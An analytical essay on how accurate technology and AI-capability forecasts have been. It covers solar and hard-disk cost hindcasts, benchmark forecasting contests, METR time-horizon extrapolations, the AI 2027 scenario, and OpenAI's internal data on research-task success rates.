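A wide enough forecast range would have included the actual outcome. Farmer and Lafond's data include hard-disk costs, with a drift of 0.58 and a K of 0.32 over 20 years. With correlated shocks, their formula gives a standard error of about a factor of six for an 11-year forecast, so a miss by a factor of 20 is about 1.7 standard errors. This is only a rough check because cost and density are different measures, but it suggests that the 40-terabyte figure was an ordinary forecast failure.

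### Solar power: a slowdown that didn't come

Solar forecasters mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* found that the average fall in energy models' projections was 2.6% a year, while actual costs fell by about 15% a year. Over a decade, those rates compound to drops of 23% and 80%.

Part of the explanation may be social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in solar prices over ten years, even though such a fall had already happened. He also thought prices might hit a floor, since a polysilicon shortage had just pushed them up. The concern was reasonable in 2021, but prices soon fell to new lows.

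Plain extrapolation did better than the models but was still inaccurate. Farmer and Lafond extended a 10% yearly decline from the 2013 solar module price of $0.82 per watt, which gives about $0.30 for 2023. At the end of 2023, when factories were producing far more than they could sell, standard modules cost about $0.13, or roughly $0.10 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was therefore about three times the actual price. The 95% range, from about $0.07 to $1.25, included the actual price but was too wide to be of much use to someone planning a power station.

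Forecasts of global solar power use have been wrong in both directions. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a high-renewables scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, at a time when their share was below 1%. By 2024 that share had reached about 7%, after doubling roughly every three years, and needed just over one more doubling in 26 years to reach 16%. The agency does not call its scenarios predictions, but it meant this one to be optimistic.

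Farmer and Lafond compared the agency's scenario with a simple trend extrapolation, which assumed no slowdown and had solar reaching 20% of all energy use, not just electricity, by 2027. Even on a generous method of counting, solar supplied about 3% in 2024, so reaching 20% would have required nearly three more doublings in three years. The agency's scenario, however, assumed too sharp a slowdown.

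Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and that they had no good error estimates for their extrapolation. Market share has a ceiling, and its growth rate has to fall long before it reaches that ceiling. Cost per watt has no such fixed limit on progress, so a long exponential decline is easier to sustain.

### S-curves as a general rule

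The hard-disk case seems to support forecasters who expect growth to level off, since any one production method eventually runs out of improvements, and an S-curve describes this well. *The real cost of sequencing* argues that long exponential trends in computing are a series of S-curves, with each new method taking over as the old one flattens. If so, forecasters have to predict whether the next method will arrive in time, as perpendicular recording did for hard disks and heat-assisted recording did not.

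Forecasters often use the S-curve as a rule for how any technology develops. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched 5,498 publications and found 25 studies that met their criteria for quantitative extrapolation. S-curves were still among the most popular methods. Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, and Tsai and colleagues note that the field has no generally accepted best method.

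In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets and found that a single S-curve described it poorly. Performance usually stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, whereas in the textbook pattern a new technology starts below the old one and overtakes it once.

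S-curve forecasts can be badly wrong when a technology improves in jumps, because a logistic curve fitted to a flat stretch after rapid growth puts the ceiling near the current level. If the technology is only between jumps, that ceiling will be far too low. Jumps also cause timing errors in exponential forecasts. A technology can follow a steady trend over 30 years and still reach a particular target five years early or late, depending on when the next jump comes.

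S-curves have also performed poorly in forecasting the spread of products through a market, which should suit them because it has an obvious ceiling. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* ran hindcasts with 72 model variants and found that logistic curves performed worst on average. A likely reason is that S-curves fitted early are uncertain, which *Beyond S-curves* (2022) counts as a major drawback of the method.

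This evidence counts against adding a ceiling by default, without a physical or economic reason to put it at a particular level. It doesn't show that exponentials are always better than logistic curves. The study by Nagy and colleagues can't be used to rank the two, because the six formulas it compared did not include a logistic curve.

### Technologies missing from the data

The error rates from the hindcasts apply to technologies that someone had reason to keep recording. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data in a consistent unit, which excluded any technology that failed after four years or changed so much that the old unit no longer made sense. Lafond and colleagues took their series from published studies of experience curves and warn of a strong sample bias, because researchers tend to write such studies about products that became cheaper.

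Farmer and Lafond also narrowed their sample from 66 technologies to the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. This selection makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it uses information that a forecaster at the start of the record would not have had. A technology that improved for eight years and then stalled could fail the test because of the stall, and the results would then leave out the bad forecasts made for it.

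Many of the series are short and noisy, and products such as televisions improved in ways that their price doesn't show, so Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would produce smaller forecast errors. They also repeated the analysis with random halves of their sample and got much the same results. No small group of technologies therefore accounts for the findings, but this test can't show how technologies missing from the sample would have changed them.

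A more basic difference from AI benchmarks is that a cost series can't saturate. Buyers still pay a price for a watt or a gigabyte however cheap it becomes, so the newest reading is about as reliable as the older ones. On a benchmark, the newest reading is often the least reliable, and the random-walk method starts its forecast there, so any error in that reading carries over in full. New test suites can also change the measured growth rate, a problem that prices in constant dollars largely avoid. Errors from cost hindcasts are therefore more likely to understate the errors in benchmark forecasts than to overstate them.

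If METR's time horizon in early 2025 had been as volatile, relative to its rate of growth, as the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, forecast errors would be much larger than those from a regression line. A seven-month doubling time is a drift of about 1.2 a year, which would imply a volatility (K) of about 0.9. With six years of data, the standard error for the date of reaching a one-month horizon would be about two years, or more than two and a half with correlated shocks, compared with five months from the regression formula.

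This applies a relationship found in cost data to capabilities, and extrapolates it beyond the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, which had a drift of 0.84. But the data in METR's 2025 chart don't rule it out. Points from a random walk with a K of 0.9 would typically scatter by about 0.8 doublings around a line fitted to six years of data, and the points on the chart scatter by about 0.7.

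## How dated forecasts of AI capability have fared

Hindcasts test a formula, but a real forecast also depends on the person who picks the formula and decides when to override it. Testing both requires predictions published in advance. For AI, few such predictions specify both a capability level and a date, and most of those are less than two years old.

### Test scores a year ahead

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on four AI benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

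The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognizing deliberately altered images.

The forecasters did not expect a MATH score above 50% until 2025, which was about three years too late. But Google released the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Minerva had come out a day later, their forecast for the closing date would have looked too optimistic.

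Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains only part of the miss. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's range for 2026.

The second year went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result (69.6%) fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated the gain from each. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, but the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten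 that newer models would also train on more data.

A separate tournament in 2022 asked participants to predict benchmark scores for 2024. In the first round, "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records, gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by then, but one did so a year early. They had not accounted for Minerva, a model that came out around the time they were answering.

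In a larger survey, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025. The table shows the four benchmarks scored as percentages, using figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Each error is the result minus the median forecast.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
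| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7 | −0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +13 | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +1 | 0.0 |

The median forecast was also close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, although the result covers only five of the seven problems. Some forecasters predicted scores above what appears to be the theoretical maximum.

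The SWE-bench Verified error looks much smaller than the OSWorld one in percentage points, but the two are nearly the same size in log-odds, because points are harder to gain near the top. A forecast of 88% also can't be more than 12 points too low. Measuring errors in percentage points therefore makes underestimates look smaller on nearly saturated tests.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Some forecasters who explained their answers had not extrapolated the trend and reasoned only that the test was hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The accurate FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 after the survey had opened, which raised the best score to 24%, and anyone who answered later could start from that score.

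### METR's trend and GPT-5

The time-horizon trend line that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 crosses the one-month target in late 2029. Working back from that date puts the line at about 65 minutes in August 2025. The error formula used earlier for that chart gives an 80% prediction interval for a new model of roughly 30 minutes to two and a quarter hours. METR measured GPT-5 that month at 2 hours 17 minutes, at the upper edge of the interval.

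If the extrapolation instead starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes, doubling every seven months gives 1 hour 41 minutes by GPT-5's release date, and doubling every four months gives two and a half hours. GPT-5's time horizon fell between the two, closer to the faster trend. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded only that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

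GPT-5 disappointed Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Its measured time horizon was above METR's trend line, but he had thought a horizon of eight hours plausible by then. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He projected that the horizon would double every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. On that path, it would have been about 4 hours 50 minutes in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out with a measured horizon of 12 hours.

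METR made a more cautious forecast in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated an upper bound on the time horizon of OpenAI's next models to judge whether they could be dangerous. METR resampled its data many times, extrapolated each sample to April 2026, and took the 97.5th percentile, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. The bound held for the OpenAI models METR measured. GPT-5.2 reached 6 hours 34 minutes, and GPT-5.6, measured two months after the deadline, reached 11 hours 18 minutes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which the bound did not cover, came close to it in February.

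METR's task suite could barely have shown a violation of the forecast. METR had constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task, and its time horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours with seven faulty tasks excluded. METR enlarged the suite in January, before the forecast's deadline.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median because growth might recently have sped up.

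Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at a 12-hour horizon. Her median forecast implied that the horizon would double every 5.7 months and reach 12 hours in early July, so the result came about five months early. In early March she revised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite was nearly saturated, so she looked at the tasks themselves. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. With ten months of progress left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

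She also gave a reason why growth might speed up on longer tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project usually has parts that different people can do. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might be able to divide much larger projects among them. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

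Her original forecast formally resolves on December 31. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new task set, 12 hours in February would become about 96 hours by then, close to her revised guess. Readings from the older suite can't confirm this extrapolation.

A lower bound from a saturated test can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Suppose three forecasters had predicted time horizons of 8, 24 and 100 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at "at least 16 hours". Taken at face value, that reading rules out 8 hours and is equally compatible with 24 and 100. It also doesn't show how far off the 8-hour forecast was, which would be 1.3 doublings too low if the true horizon was 20 hours and 4.6 if it was 200. A track record built on saturated tests will therefore make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

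Cotra had also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five that she thought it had about a 20% chance of managing. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of mid-August. Of the five likelier tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game, earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and probably written a passable visual novel. It had not clearly organized a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute film. Of the five less likely tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach, and organizing a wedding was far off.

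She estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities were better calibrated than that suggests. They implied about five successes out of ten by December, so three or four by August is roughly what one would expect.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario predicted that coding agents would substantially speed up AI research in 2027 and that superintelligence would follow by early 2028. The group based these dates partly on METR's time horizons, which its model allowed to grow faster than exponentially.

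That curve drew the most criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal argued that a model needs either a strong conceptual basis or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. *The practical value of flawed models*, by a sympathetic reader who was still unconvinced by the curve, describes setting the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replied that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

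If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling, so the end date depends heavily on the assumed rate. Misjudging today's horizon by a factor of two moves that date by at most one doubling time, while a 20% error in the first doubling time moves it by 20% of the time remaining. The criticism therefore addressed the right part of the model, although an unproven curve can still be roughly right.

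In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the first months of their own scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If the scenario took six months to reach some level and actual progress took nine, the pace was 67%. They put the overall pace at about 65%. This figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

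The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used. The group drew its published chart wrongly, and METR's 80% horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the actual model. The corrected curve is the fair test of the model, while the faulty one shows what readers were led to expect. The corrected curve will soon be much harder to match, since it predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Mythos had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in the spring, so reaching that level would take a doubling roughly every seven weeks.

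Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research reached only 17% of the value the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that its starting estimate for early 2025 was too high, and was made before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It said the speed-up did grow during 2025, but from a lower level.

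*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The group then moved its dates earlier again. The table's figures come from the group's grading and two of its updates, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland's earlier median for an AI researcher comes from a post quoted by Mowshowitz.

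| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| February 2026 | Lifland | Full automation of coding | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
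| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The group defines an AI researcher as superhuman if a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

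METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the November change. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that followed only about a 4% chance. Mowshowitz also expects fast progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Nobody can score these medians yet. But the group's central dates moved back by several years in one update and forward by up to three in another, so any of them needs a range of several years. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already named two "huge weaknesses" of extrapolating time horizons: nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about the curve's shape. They began supplementing time horizons with estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers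 and of AI company revenue.

### Errors in level, rate and date

Multiplying a forecast's error in doublings by the doubling time gives its error in date, as the table shows for three time-horizon forecasts. The predictions for February 2026 come from the paths implied by the forecasters' doubling times.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Level too low by | Date too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
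| METR's long-run line, March 2025 | 65 minutes in August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.1 doublings | 7 to 8 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes in February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.3 doublings | 7 months |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes in February 2026 | 12 hours | 0.9 doublings | 5 months |

On a curve this steep, missing the horizon by a factor of two or more is the same error as being half a year late. For distant targets, it matters more whether the error came from the starting level or the growth rate, because only an error in the rate increases with the distance to the target.

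Greenblatt and Cotra both started from the latest measurement, so their errors probably came from the growth rates they assumed or from noise in the new measurement. Noise could explain most of the February miss, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to about five hours. It is a less plausible explanation for the Mythos miss, because by that model's release Greenblatt's forecast had reached about six hours and Cotra's about eight, both below the bottom of METR's interval.

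The revenue question in the AI Digest survey makes it easier to separate errors in the starting level from errors in the growth rate. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI data from August 2024. The actual figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and faster growth than forecast accounts for another 1.4.

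### Faster curves or wider ranges

These results favor extrapolation over relying on a general sense that a test is hard, which is how some forecasters got Cybench wrong. They also count against assuming an early slowdown, as in the plateau fitted to METR's chart.

Assuming faster growth would have improved forecasts of time horizons in 2026, but it would have made several 2025 forecasts worse. AI 2027 and the AI Digest forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Greenblatt had taken an eight-hour horizon seriously, but GPT-5 managed just over two hours. Cotra placed third in the AI Digest survey even though she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. If she had corrected for that by lowering her 2026 forecasts, her time horizon forecast would have been even further off.

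Wider ranges would have helped in both years. Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile range for the end of 2026 was 15 to 40 hours. The random-walk formula from the technology hindcasts, with a volatility of 0.9 and six years of data, gives about 11 to 54 hours around the same median. The difference matters most in the tails. If errors are normally distributed on a log scale, her range implies about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, and the wider range implies about 7%. The wider range is less convenient for planning, but it would have shown that her later guess was a realistic possibility.

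The scores can teach us only a limited amount because the forecasts are not independent. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a weakness of the field, but argue that the shift to earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. But the forecasters read many of the same charts. After METR's November report, several of them shifted their forecasts together based on evidence that Anthropic had largely redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the community as a small world.

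The forecasts can also share an error that benchmark scores won't correct. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's chart far exceed the work AI does inside AI companies. On METR's own scale, the three misses in the table come from only two models. If the reading for Opus 4.6 was unusually high, that would explain two of them.

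## From benchmark results to real-world targets

A forecaster could predict METR's time horizon perfectly and still be years off about when AI will reach a real-world target, because someone first has to define the target. For example, "AI automates a month of a researcher's work" could mean one project that takes a month or a month's worth of hour-long tasks, and an AI system might manage the hour-long tasks years before the project. The forecaster then has to estimate what benchmark level corresponds to the chosen definition. That estimate has its own error, and the corresponding level may change over time.

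OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, announces that the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This target is loose because its definition includes no success rate. OpenAI's figures for October put its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours at 35%, which is compatible with the announcement but probably not what most readers took from it. Labels like this can stop matching what they originally described, as chipmakers' node names did.

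### Constant and widening gaps

Suppose the time horizon of AI agents is 32 times shorter in real research than on a benchmark. If that ratio never changes, the real-world curve has the same shape as the benchmark curve but stays five doublings behind it. At four months per doubling, every target arrives 20 months later than on the benchmark curve. If the true ratio could be as low as half or as high as twice the estimate, that adds four months of uncertainty in each direction.

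A widening gap does more damage, because it lowers the growth rate of the real curve:

1 ÷ real doubling time = 1 ÷ benchmark doubling time − 1 ÷ doubling time of the gap

The table starts from a benchmark horizon of 16 hours and a real horizon of 30 minutes, with the benchmark horizon doubling every four months. The target is 167 hours of real work.

| Gap of 32 | Real doubling time | Months until the target |
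|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 3 months | 25 |
| Stays constant | 4 months | 34 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6 months | 50 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 12 months | 101 |

The benchmark horizon reaches 167 hours after 14 months in every row. If the gap doubled every four months, the real horizon would not grow. The trend in the gap therefore matters more for a distant target than the gap's present size. The trend is also harder to measure, because it requires comparable data on real work from at least two dates.

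### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published data of this kind twice, in the September report and in a November sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates come from everyday work rather than a fixed test. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam, so a forecaster shouldn't join the two reports' figures into one series.

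Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rates, because outcomes are clearest in work that is easy to check, and agents do that work best. AI judges can also be too generous. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as the human evaluators did, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. The task was easier for OpenAI's classifier, which counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could establish.

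Success also doesn't always mean the agent worked alone. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where researchers mostly use the models as assistants and fully autonomous contributions are still rare, according to Infobae.

The rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines rates from OpenAI's November report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

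| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A real project usually needs several of these tasks. If an agent had to launch a training run, monitor it and write the serving code, with nobody correcting its mistakes, it would succeed about 7% of the time, assuming the three steps are independent. If a person corrects its mistakes, the steps it does badly take up that person's time instead. If agents did four fifths of a researcher's work instantly but didn't help with the rest, the researcher would get at most five times as much done. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck.

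As iXBT notes, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The September report found that they were delegating longer and higher-level work. If the three-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, agents improved by more than the rates indicate. But researchers may also have learned which requests work and stopped making those that fail, which would raise the rates even if the models had not improved.

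### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the internal data to argue that benchmark curves are badly misleading about both the current level of AI and its growth. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model.

Naam compared these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so people use the index to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't measured. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam found that the index-based estimates at 80%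 success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, so the estimates must have been about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. The original AI 2027 projection was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam thinks the gap comes from how people build benchmarks. A test that a computer can score needs tasks with clear right answers, and much of the work even in programming doesn't have them. He also found that the gap was growing. From June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted.

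The argument depends mostly on the claim about growth. Factors of 33 and 41 are 5.0 and 5.4 doublings, or 20 to 21 months if each doubling takes four months. That is a serious error for anyone planning for 2027, but it would not change the long-run outlook. Naam himself points out that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings.

### How firm the 33-fold gap is

The benchmark side of the comparison is a reasonable projection. In the spring, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Nine hours is about one and a half doublings above that, roughly what six months of growth would add. However, an error of five index points would halve or double the gap.

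Part of the gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR times skilled programmers who are often new to the problem, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and correctly replies that the gap is much larger than a factor of ten. But if the full factor of ten applied, it would leave only a factor of three or four unexplained, which is seven or eight months of growth instead of 20. OpenAI describes its durations only as the time "a human would take", and that human could be a specialist who knows the code or a newcomer. This does not help a forecaster whose target is a month of an expert researcher's work, because the forecast still has to convert programmer time to expert time.

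Researchers also make requests that are ambiguous or impossible, and their tools break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions. A full correction would require knowing how often people succeed at the same requests. On the longer tasks in METR's original suite, only about half of the human attempts succeeded.

The choice of 80% matters more than any of these. The two duration bands that OpenAI reports are enough for a rough check. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing a logistic curve of METR's type through the two success rates gives these horizons:

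| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four numbers support opposite conclusions depending on the success rate chosen. The time horizon on real research grew nearly as fast as the one on METR's chart at 50% success, but it hardly changed at 80%, so its gap with the chart there roughly doubled every five months. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and moved the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. In METR's formula, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. This ratio rose from about 4 in March to about 8 in October.

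Two bands are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% horizon lies far below both of them. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would rise by only eight minutes. (The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by chance, since his includes an upward adjustment.) The 80% horizon still matters in practice, because a researcher who has to redo every second task may save little time by delegating.

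The period is also very short. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index, which at five points per doubling is a little over one doubling between June and October. Naam's evidence for a widening gap is therefore one expected doubling that mostly failed to appear, at one company, while the mix of tasks was changing. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. The existence of a gap looks well supported, with estimates ranging from several-fold to 40-fold depending on whose time one counts. It is plausible that the gap is growing, but another year of data could easily overturn that finding.

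Naam criticizes the AI 2027 group's forecasts but credits the group with having said openly that benchmark times and real times might differ greatly. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the difference, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

### Work that needs judgment

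AI companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because judging the choice may take a year and people may still disagree. Lee adds that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and people, and that goals often change along the way.

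Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

In November METR tested models on tasks without an automatic check, alongside longer software tasks, on which models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than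 people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

OpenAI's agents show similar weaknesses in everyday research. According to TechRadar, they still struggle with research judgment, software quality and experiment planning, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A second AI model may not catch these mistakes. According to The Decoder, the AI judge of the freelance projects was too generous because checking such work means opening it in professional software, which current agents are bad at using.

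An expert may give a model's reports an average grade of 82% and still find none of them acceptable, because a report that is mostly right may need a full rewrite. This makes real-world targets hard to extrapolate. The number of acceptable results can stay at zero for years while the work steadily improves, then climb quickly once typical quality becomes acceptable. METR's two findings about evaluation design may be an example. A forecaster who looks only at the number of acceptable results will expect too little progress, but the average grade alone may make the target seem close already.

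OpenAI's researchers still see a gap in judgment between people and AI. According to iXBT, those who worked on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of those who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas together with an agent. One of them thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

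### Witkin's objections to METR's tasks and timings

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about when AI will replace knowledge workers. He starts from the differences between the benchmark's tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues list in their paper. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources, rarely punish a single mistake, and take place in static environments. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors of this kind. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result.

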